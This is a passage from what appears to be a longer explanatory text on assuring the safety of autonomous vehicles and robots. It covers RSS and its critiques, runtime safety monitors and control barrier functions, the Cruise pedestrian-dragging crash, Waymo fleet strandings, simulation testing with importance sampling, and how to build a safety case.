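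RSS applies the same approach to cutting in, rights of way and blocked views. It also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. These rules are meant to ensure that the car is never to blame for a crash, but it can still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape a neighbour who swerves.

That promise depends on what the car may assume about other people. For example, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at the crossing will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop and is killed, the car is not responsible under RSS. Her death would still count towards a safety target based on deaths, so complying with RSS is not enough to show that a car meets such a target.

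The assumption that the car ahead brakes no harder than B can also be false. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, pointed out that drivers fit better brakes and tyres, and that a car's own braking gets worse with heat, puddles, worn tread, bends and downhill slopes. The criticism came partly from inside the industry effort behind RSS, since Weast worked at Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars with Mobileye.

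They also found crashes that the formula does not prevent. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², and the lorry ahead is doing 14 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². If we ignore response time, the car needs 25 m to stop and the lorry needs 24.5 m, so the formula gives a gap of half a metre. But the car would gain 4.5 m on the lorry before their speeds matched, so it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The original proof assumed that the following car had the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a term for when it has the stronger brakes.

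A more serious problem for a learned system is that the formula needs correct measurements. If the car ahead is doing 10 m/s and the network estimates 13.4 m/s, the autonomous car leaves a gap of 13 m when it needs 18 m. If the network doesn't detect the car ahead at all, the formula has no input. As Volk and colleagues note, nobody can then guarantee that the autonomous car will follow even the rule against hitting someone from behind.

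Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They argued that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a target of one death in a billion hours. Two subsystems that each failed once in about 32,000 hours would meet the target if their failures were independent. But if 1% of the failures had a common cause, the subsystems would fail together about once in 3 million hours, or about 300 times the target rate.

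Another approach is to set a limit on the network's error and plan for the worst case within that limit. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the software considers every situation that could have produced the network's output and acts on the riskiest one from which it can still stay safe. If the network estimates that a pedestrian is 25 m away and its error is at most 3 m, the car drives as if she were 22 m away. This turns the network's uncertainty into a margin in metres, but the proof of safety holds only while the error stays within the limit, and no such limit covers a pedestrian the network misses completely.

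### A monitor that can overrule the network

A rule such as RSS can also be used to check a learned controller, an arrangement engineers call run-time assurance. It has four parts: a learned controller that nobody needs to trust, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, a run-time monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The monitor and switching rule run several times a second.

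1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "keep going at 13 m/s".
2. The monitor predicts where the machine will be if it carries out the command until the next check.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over, for instance by braking.
5. The learned controller regains control only when the machine is safe by some extra margin, so that control doesn't flicker back and forth.

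*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to switch between a learned controller and a backup. The backup takes over when the gap becomes too short, and the learned controller resumes once the gap is comfortably long.

With this design, engineers have to verify only the simple parts. They can retrain the network every week without repeating the proof, because the proof makes no assumption about the network's outputs. This eases the problem of software updates, which otherwise raise doubts about whether the fleet's earlier record still applies. But the design helps only with dangers that the monitor can measure, and only if retraining leaves the monitor's inputs unchanged.

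### Control barrier functions

Instead of switching abruptly, a monitor can restrict the machine gradually as it approaches danger. A control barrier function, h, measures how far the machine is from the edge of its safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets nearer.

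Suppose a hospital cart must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Then h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5 m. If the cart heads straight for the wall at speed v, h shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. If α is 0.5 per second and a learned controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the cart travels at the following speeds.

| Distance from the wall | h | Speed limit | Speed the monitor allows |
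|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit first takes effect 3.5 m from the wall, and the cart then has to slow down at 0.75 m/s². With α at 2 per second, it could keep going at 1.5 m/s until it was 1.25 m from the wall, but would then have to slow down at 3 m/s². A loaded cart on a polished floor may not be able to brake that hard, and the mathematical guarantee applies only if the cart can follow the limit.

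Engineers can allow for weak brakes by basing h on a forecast of the backup manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this for a modified F-16 fighter. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup was a level turn through 180 degrees. Their software, Guardrails, forecast the path of the aircraft if it began the turn immediately, and took the smallest safety margin along that path as h. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup command:

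command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. If β is 1, the backup supplies 5% of the command when h is 3, 50% when h is 0.7 and all of it when h reaches zero.

In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. One test restricted the aircraft to altitudes between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and others added a virtual wall or a limit on the g-force. The aircraft never crossed the wall or the altitude limits. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the software's model of how quickly the aircraft responds was too simple. The guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

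The tests show that the method can work on a fast, full-sized machine, even against someone trying to defeat it. But there were only 14 tests, and Singletary runs a company that sells such technology. The tests also left out the hardest part of the problem for a robotaxi. A human was flying, not a neural network, and the software was given the virtual wall's exact position, so it didn't have to find the wall with a camera.

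### How a monitor can fail

If the monitor relies on the same list of detected objects as the learned controller, it can't protect a pedestrian who isn't on the list. It would correctly calculate that the car had plenty of room to stop for every object on the list. A separate sensor, such as a radar or laser scanner that reacts to anything solid ahead, would help, but it may also react to a drifting plastic bag.

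Even very rare false alarms add up. If a monitor checks the road ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, the car brakes hard needlessly about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 360 times a day, and each time the driver behind might fail to stop. The engineers could require three detections in a row before the car brakes, but at 13.4 m/s the car would travel another 2.7 m during the extra 0.2 seconds.

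Finally, the monitor can act too late. Suppose it waits to brake until an obstacle is 22 m away, the stopping distance on a dry track. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 17 mph, even though the monitor worked as designed. Uber deliberately introduced the same kind of delay by suppressing hard braking for one second.

### Why stopping is not always safe

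A monitor also needs a fallback, which is a safe action to switch to when the machine cannot continue safely. The right fallback depends on the situation. Stopping is the obvious choice for a road vehicle, but a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit by a train. A walking robot that cuts power to its motors may fall on someone.

| Fallback | When it helps | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
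| Stop at once | Someone is under the car or just in front of it | The car is on a railway crossing or in fast traffic |
| Pull over | A sensor fails on a busy road | Someone is under the car or beside it |
| Drive on slowly to a safer place | The car is in a tunnel or junction | The brakes or detectors are failing |
| Wait for a remote operator | The scene is confusing but nobody is in danger | The signal is lost, or many cars need help at once |

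The car has to understand its situation when something has already gone wrong, even if its fallback has been proven safe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* proves that the fallback response will not cause a collision if it begins in a state that meets the proof's conditions. If the car is wrong about its state, the proof doesn't apply.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore began to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, 20 feet (6 m). She was seriously injured but survived.

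Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises its findings. Before the human driver hit the woman, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car. The Cruise car then hit her, misclassified the collision, and headed for the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also concluded the car could not have predicted the accident. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

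The dragging was a separate failure that designers could have guarded against, even if nothing could have prevented the first impact. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a light side impact, because it clears the lane, but the car needed a stricter condition for moving again. For example, its designers could have required it to stay still after any impact if it could no longer account for a person it had just been tracking. The car would then sometimes have blocked a lane unnecessarily, but that is much less serious than moving when someone may be under the wheels. A pressure sensor or camera beneath the car could have provided an independent check.

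The crash also led to a dispute about what Cruise told regulators. Cruise said in a statement that the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging at several meetings, but that its staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, even when a poor connection kept officials from seeing it. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

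That last finding calls for some caution. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The technical account also comes from a firm that Cruise paid. Koopman (2024) based a safety analysis of the crash on the two reviews, but had only a redacted version of the technical account. Still, both reviews contain findings damaging to Cruise, which makes those findings more credible.

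### Robotaxis stuck in San Francisco

Autonomous cars that stop in the wrong place can cause trouble without a collision, especially when many do it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left nearly 130,000 people without electricity and knocked out traffic signals across about a third of the city. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that autonomous cars stopped in junctions and blocked major streets. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, then said it was updating its cars to recognise power cuts better and follow emergency traffic rules. It also promised more training for firefighters and police on dealing with its cars.

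On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic. Some ran out of battery, shuttle buses were trapped in the same congestion, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the cars. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number of stranded cars at around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* puts it in the dozens. Neither reports any injuries, though one car caught fire after driving over fireworks. Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* reports that, to prepare for the evening, Waymo had reduced its service near the waterfront and sent a representative to the city's emergency centre.

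A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. Lautier puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at about 1,000 cars. If each car in such a fleet needs a remote operator for five minutes once every 100 hours, the fleet makes about ten requests an hour, which one operator could almost handle. But if a power cut stops a third of the cars, the company has 333 requests, and 20 operators would need nearly an hour and a half to clear them. Planning for the average number of requests gives no protection against a failure that many cars share.

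Battery charge needs a margin too. A car that drew 2 kW while standing still would use 8 kWh in a four-hour jam. With a safety factor of 2, it should enter a crowded area only if it has at least 16 kWh more than its journey requires.

In mid-July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary and summed up his demand as "Prove it before you deploy it". According to News Anyway, he wanted robotaxi companies to show that they can clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city, and withstand surges in traffic and demand. Lurie had earlier championed Waymo's expansion. He wrote to the state because he has little legal power over robotaxis himself.

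Waymo replied that it appreciated Lurie's input, would keep working with the city, and had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches. That is evidence that the fleet can cope with some crowds, but a planned match with working traffic signals is a much easier test than a power cut or a night of gridlock. Waymo did not say in its reply whether it would accept the tests Lurie asked for.

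Such tests would need pass marks, such as clearing a blocked lane within 15 minutes while the surrounding streets are jammed. They would also have to cover the whole operation, including the remote operators and tow trucks. Lurie worried that the same stalled cars could have blocked an ambulance or a fire engine. On 8 July, NHTSA had written to the major developers about driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked firefighters. News Anyway reports that the regulator called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". Developers therefore can't wait until after release to deal with them.

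## Testing in simulation, on tracks and under supervision

Before release, developers test for dangers such as a vehicle blocking an emergency scene. They usually start with recorded data and simulation, then move to a closed track and finally to public roads with an attendant on board. Each step costs more per mile than the one before but is closer to real conditions.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
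|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether new software detects what earlier drives recorded | How people would have reacted to the new software |
| Simulation | How the car copes with thousands of dangerous situations, without hurting anyone | Dangers that the simulator does not include |
| Closed track | How the real sensors, brakes and tyres perform in a staged event | How often that event happens in traffic |
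| Supervised public driving | Fairly common failures in real traffic | Very rare failures, or how the car does without its attendant |

Developers also alternate between these tests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that Waymo turns events from road logs into simulated scenarios and uses track tests to check the simulator. The company considers neither simulation nor real driving enough on its own.

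Developers can easily replay a recorded drive through new software, but the recording stops being realistic as soon as the software does something different. Suppose a recorded car is following 15 m behind the test car at the same speed. If the new software brakes at 3 m/s² where the old software did not brake, the recorded car continues at its original speed and hits the test car after about 3.2 seconds. A real driver would probably have slowed down. Developers therefore need a model of how other people would have reacted, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that such models are fairly uncertain.

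### Where the scenarios come from

A scenario is a short traffic situation with stated conditions, such as a car cutting in 10 m ahead. Developers take scenarios from crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic and deliberate searches.

Crash records show which situations hurt people. But they come from police reports and later investigations, so they contain little detail about how everyone was moving before the crash. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo therefore also bases test scenarios on dashboard camera footage and a large study that filmed ordinary drivers, including their near misses. It then checks its scenarios against the crash data to confirm that they cover every known type of crash.

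In a deliberate search, a program varies the conditions until the simulated car crashes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes this method in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026), a reprint of the company's own text. Zoox's program searches for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, tests variations of them, and weights the results by how often the fleet encounters such conditions. A search can always find a crash that no car could avoid, such as one with a pedestrian who steps out 2 m ahead, so testers also need a rule for excluding such crashes.

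Liu and colleagues based their rule on human braking. Their Driver Licensing Test, developed at the University of Michigan's Mcity test site, covers 14 scenarios. For the cut-in scenario, they extracted 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and described each by the distance between the cars and their relative speed. They calculated how hard the test car would have to brake at each combination of distance and speed, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They excluded combinations that required almost no braking or harder braking than any human had managed, and chose more tests from the most dangerous of the rest.

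The whole test has 723 cases across 14 scenarios. Each case runs three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails its scenario. In simulation, the open-source driving program Autoware passed 499 cases (69%) but only 6 scenarios.

| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crossing | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Car follows another vehicle | 40 | 0 |
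| Another vehicle cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |

As in Tempe, the software responded poorly to people crossing the road away from a crossing. In one case that the testers rated low-risk, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away at the start, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a case that ends in a collision one time in ten would still pass all three runs 73% of the time.

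### What coverage leaves out

The 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of the crashes in the domain, according to Liu and colleagues, who do not claim that the set is complete. That percentage is based on types of crash, and each type includes a huge number of situations. Their cut-in scenario has two variables, but a real cut-in also involves a road surface, a light level and perhaps a lorry close behind. Ten conditions with five possible values each make about 9.8 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they may miss a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together.

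The percentage is also based on crashes caused mostly by human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from a machine's. No police database would have led testers to check whether a car discards a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassifies her.

Testers should cover ordinary scenes as well as strange ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a developer who tested only strange scenes would miss most of the crashes. Strange scenes may still be more dangerous per mile. If 98% of miles were ordinary and had 90% of the crashes, the other 2% would have more than five times as many crashes per mile.

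Developers can also overfit to a known test set, which means that the software improves on the test but not on the road. An engineer might fix a collision with a cyclist 12 m away in a way that does nothing for a cyclist 14 m away. This can happen even if nobody adjusts the software to the test. Suppose developers test 20 versions on the same 200 scenarios, each version would fail 5% of such scenarios in the long run, and the versions' results vary independently. The best version will typically fail only about 5 of the 200, or 2.5%. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they halve the apparent failure rate without making the car any safer.

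To avoid overfitting, developers can keep some scenarios hidden from their engineers and use them only once, or generate new ones for each test. Waymo keeps its collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics secret from the public. That doesn't stop its engineers from overfitting, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether they have. An independent tester with hidden scenarios could prevent overfitting and check for it.

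### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

A scenario score is not a crash rate, because testers decide how many dangerous cases to include. To estimate a rate, they could run simulated traffic at random and count the failures. If r is the true chance of failure in a run and n is the number of independent runs, the typical error as a share of r is

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × r)

For an error of 10%, n × r must be 100, so the testers need about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs, or about 384 million to be 95% confident of being within 10%. If each run took a minute, 100 million runs would take one computer 190 years, or 1,000 computers about ten weeks, during which the developers might update the software several times.

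Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Testers make dangerous events much more common in the simulator and then give each run a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × sum over runs of F(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is everything that happens in a run, and F(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of x is p(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in the altered simulator.

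Suppose a very close cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 natural runs, and the car crashes in 1% of those runs, so its crash rate is one in a million. The testers alter the simulator so that half of all runs include such a cut-in. Each run with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the car would crash about 100 times, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The testers would need 100 million natural runs to reach the same accuracy.

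The method can badly underestimate the crash rate if the testers overlook a type of failure. Suppose pedestrians step out from behind a lorry in one of every 5,000 natural runs, and the car also hits 1% of them. This raises the true crash rate to three in a million. If the altered simulator never includes these pedestrians, the estimate stays at one in a million. Adding more runs makes the testers more confident in that estimate, even though it is only a third of the true rate.

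Including these pedestrians too rarely in the altered simulator is not much better. If they appear in one of every 100,000 runs, the chance that the car will hit one at any point in 20,000 runs is only 0.2%, so the estimate will almost always be one in a million. If the car hits one, that run has a weight of 20, and the estimate rises to about one in 1,000. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over all possible results is correct, but nearly every individual result is wrong.

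Testers can draw 10% of the runs from natural traffic, so that no weight exceeds 10. This reduces the overestimate, but a collision with one of these pedestrians, now with a weight of about 7, would still raise the estimate to about one in 2,900, more than 100 times the true rate. There is also a chance of over 99% that 20,000 runs would include no such collision, so someone has to think of the problem or see it on the road to find it reliably.

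### Crash rates in simulated traffic

In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used importance sampling on whole trips through a simulated copy of Mcity. Other simulated road users occasionally do something dangerous, and each such event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to brake when a vehicle within 20 m ahead is moving at least 5 m/s slower. They estimate that the method measures crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in natural traffic.

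From about 6,000 episodes, they estimated that Autoware would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times their figure for human drivers of 1.86 crashes per million miles. Liu and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, used the same approach in the Driving Intelligence Test, the second part of their assessment. About 3,500 laps of that test produced the figure cited earlier of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

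The gap between 1,000 and 2,000 arises partly because the second study used a different human benchmark, 3.00 crashes per million miles. With that benchmark, Sun and colleagues' multiple would have been about 1,400. Both studies report 936 hours of running time, so they may draw on the same simulations. Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the car got stuck, which could explain some of the remaining difference. Excluding those laps makes sense for measuring how the car drives, but a car stuck in a roundabout is also dangerous.

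In one such failure, Autoware moved aside when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, and then could not continue. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

In another crash, a vehicle cut in and Autoware braked to a complete stop, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. If the scenario had ended once the car avoided the cut-in, it would have counted as a pass. Sun and colleagues note that Autoware was not the main cause, but that moving off sooner could have reduced the risk.

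In both studies, the simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects. The crash rates therefore measure only its decisions, and a car that had to find those objects with its own sensors would probably crash more often. Poor results in such tests can show that a car is far from ready, but good results would not show how often it fails to detect pedestrians, which is the failure that worries safety engineers most.

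The researchers' method for choosing which events to make more common also has a limitation. At each dangerous moment, they identified the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely. They judged the danger using a model of a human driver in place of the test car. This works well for a cut-in, which endangers any car, but it doesn't direct the search towards scenes that cause errors only in a neural network.

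### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator needs testing too, because a small error in it can make a car pass a test in which the real car would crash. Suppose the simulator assumes a car travelling at 13.4 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², but the real car manages only 7 m/s². The simulated car stops in 11.2 m and the real one in 12.8 m. If the simulated car stops 1 m short of a pedestrian, the real one hits her at about 6.5 mph.

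Engineers can catch this kind of error by repeating the same braking manoeuvre on a track. Webb and colleagues report that Waymo does this, but give no figures for how closely the track and simulation results agree. Simulated sensors and simulated people are harder to check, and Liu and colleagues name both as main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

They did measure one part of the gap for driving. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, about 2% below the rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The simulation also reproduced the mix of crash types and locations in Ann Arbor. However, the researchers had used crash records from the same five years to set how often simulated drivers made mistakes, so the close match mainly shows that they adjusted the model successfully. Predicting crashes in another city would be a stronger test. They also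 had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waits at traffic lights, although density affects how often cars get in each other's way.

Track tests can replace some of the simulated parts with real ones. The Mcity team tested a Tesla Model 3 with dummies of a car and a child, mounted on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla relied on its own sensors and passed all ten cases, which came from two of the scenarios. With 95% confidence, ten passes show only that the failure rate in such cases is no higher than 26%. The team also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware among virtual vehicles, and saw crashes similar to those in simulation. They gave the software the virtual vehicles' exact positions, so this test checked the real steering and brakes but not the sensors.

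The gap between simulation and reality can be larger for robots that handle objects, because their performance depends on friction and contact as well as on what the cameras see. The F1 score of SAFECAST's failure alarm for the π0 network fell from 0.75 in simulation to 0.54 on a real arm, where an alarm that went off every time would have scored higher. Different tasks and scarce calibration data may explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer who had tested only in simulation would have overestimated how well the alarm worked on the real arm.

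### What an attendant hides

On public roads, a trained attendant takes over when the car makes a mistake. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that human control is the main protection described in published work on demonstrating prototypes. Attendants tend to become less attentive when the car rarely fails, as the Tempe crash illustrated. A car that averaged 25 mph and needed help once every 10,000 miles would go 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between interventions, and each week without one would make the car seem more trustworthy.

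Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its attendant catches 99% of these mistakes, so the car crashes once per million miles. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 100,000 miles, but the attendant gets bored and catches only 90% of them, the crash rate stays the same. The crash record would not show that the car had improved or that the attendant had got worse.

Supervised testing can also injure test drivers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to workplace safety data that TechCrunch obtained. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their test cars were still braking too hard when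 the software detected things that weren't there.

A common measure of supervised driving is the number of disengagements, which are times when the attendant takes over or the software hands back control. Disengagements are easy to count but hard to interpret. A company can reduce them by choosing easier roads, or by telling attendants to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the trial more dangerous. Attendants also take over when the car would have been fine.

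| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disengagements | 50 | 10 |
| Disengagements that prevented a collision | 2 | 5 |

Company B has a fifth as many disengagements, but without attendants its cars would have had two and a half times as many collisions.

To tell the two kinds apart, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the attendant had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the company's driving. The real car drove nearly all the distance, so only the moments after each takeover need simulating. Those moments matter most, and the result depends on how the simulation models other people's reactions. If a simulated pedestrian jumps back in time, no collision is counted.

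### How Waymo and Zoox decide to remove the attendant

By September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven themselves for over 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those miles, about 0.4%, were without an attendant in the car. Early that year, 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in Arizona had no attendant. Webb and colleagues report that before removing attendants, the company predicted how well the car would avoid crashes, complete trips and follow traffic rules. It also examined how the car would respond to its own faults with no attendant to help. It then started with a few cars in a small area.

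Waymo has since published a fuller account. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company applies to each release. Some concern the work behind the car, such as whether engineers have completed the hazard analysis, verified each requirement and dealt with security weaknesses. Others concern its behaviour:

- **Collision avoidance.** Waymo compares the car with a model of a sober, attentive driver in conflicts that other people start.
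- **Predicted collisions.** It compares the expected crash rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark.
- **Impeded progress.** It sets limits on improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, which were the problem in San Francisco.
- **Severe injuries.** It looks at how the car handles the most dangerous scenarios and how often engineers are still discovering new ones.

The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits on its mileage or locations. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release.

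Zoox had to test differently because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals for an attendant to use. Qi Hommes, a vice president at the company, told Axios that it relied more on analysis and simulation than on driving many miles (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Before approving driverless use, Zoox also tests the final software on the road in modified ordinary vehicles with human drivers. These drives test the software in real traffic, but they can't fully test the robotaxi's own brakes and body.

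| | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision rule | Judgement across twelve criteria | One combined risk estimate, plus further tests |
| Human comparison | Adjusted crash rates and a model of an attentive driver | Crash rates adjusted for road speed, and ordinary drivers in rare scenarios |
| Supervised driving | Millions of miles before driverless service | Final check in modified vehicles |
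| Not disclosed | The pass marks for the twelve criteria | How much safer than humans is enough, and the fleet's current estimate |

The companies disagree about whether anyone can add up all the risks. Zoox expresses the total as miles per collision, injury or death, and includes mistakes by remote staff. Favarò and colleagues consider a complete numerical total unachievable at present. In a hypothetical example, software causes 1 crash per million miles, faulty hardware causes 0.1 and remote staff cause 0.05. The total is 1.15, or one crash about every 870,000 miles. If the figure for remote staff was a guess and the true rate is 0.5, the average distance between crashes drops to 625,000 miles.

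Others can still compare a total with what happens on the road, if the company publishes it. Waymo's approach involves fewer doubtful estimates, but outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped a release. The two approaches differ less in practice than this suggests, because Zoox also considers its total insufficient for rare dangers and adds separate tests for them, as CleanTechnica's reprint shows. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a car is ready.

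Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving had given Zoox quite high confidence in its predictions. At the 2013 US rates, human drivers would have about six reported crashes and 0.03 deaths over that distance. If the robotaxis were twice as safe, we would expect about three reported crashes, but the count could easily fall anywhere from one to five by chance. Zoox can check its predictions of minor collisions more closely because these are more common, but it can hardly test its prediction of deaths with 3 million miles of driving.

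Outsiders can check even less. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox never defines "significantly safer" and does not publish its current estimate. About three weeks before it released the framework, the company recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. NHTSA's record of the recall shows that the affected software had been on public roads since 23 April 2026. Zoox's program may search thoroughly for simulated collisions, but it can find a danger like this only if the simulator includes realistic smoke.

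## Writing the safety case and meeting the technical standards

The developers of an autonomous machine have to explain what their test results prove and which dangers remain unresolved, because the results alone do not show that the machine is safe enough to release. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use.

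A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a restaurant might claim that its fridge keeps food safe, and offer a month of temperature readings as evidence. The argument is that bacteria grow slowly at those temperatures. This argument rests on the assumption that the thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer reads 4 °C too low, the claim may be false even though the readings were recorded faithfully.

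### A safety case for one claim

The developers of the delivery robot described earlier might claim that it yields to pedestrians in its operating area. They would first need to define "yields", for example as stopping at least 0.5 m short of anyone who is in the robot's path or about to enter it.

At 7 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot takes about 1.9 m and 1.5 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 2.1 m in that time. To keep the 0.5 m gap, the robot has to detect her at least 4.5 m away. If the developers require detection at 6 m, the safety factor is 1.33. The main claim then depends on four smaller claims.

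| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The camera network detects people 6 m away | It missed none of 3,000 people in tests | The people in the tests resemble those in the area |
| A laser scanner stops the robot if the camera misses someone | With the camera covered, it missed none of 300 people | The camera and the scanner fail independently |
| The robot stops within 2 m | 200 braking tests on wet slopes | The brakes stay as good in service |
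| The robot stays in its operating area | Position logs and tests at the edge of the map | The map is correct |

The argument is that if the robot is where it should be, the camera or the scanner will detect the person and the brakes will stop the robot in time. By the rule of three, the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 and the scanner fewer than 1 in 100, each with 95% confidence. If both limits hold and the failures are independent, both sensors will miss the same person less than once in 100,000 encounters. A fleet of 50 robots that each meet 100 people a day would then fail to yield, on average, less than once every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the safety target.

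The weakest assumption in the safety case is probably the one about the people in the tests. Suppose the testers used only adults, while 2% of the people the robots meet are toddlers. If the camera misses 10% of toddlers and the scanner, mounted too high, misses half of those, the fleet will fail to yield five times a day. That is 100 times the rate in the safety case, although every test result in it is correct.

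Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. The developers could respond to this one by lowering the scanner and repeating the tests with toddler-sized dummies. They could also keep the robots away from nursery schools, but they would then have to show that few toddlers walk elsewhere in the area.

### Standards for faults

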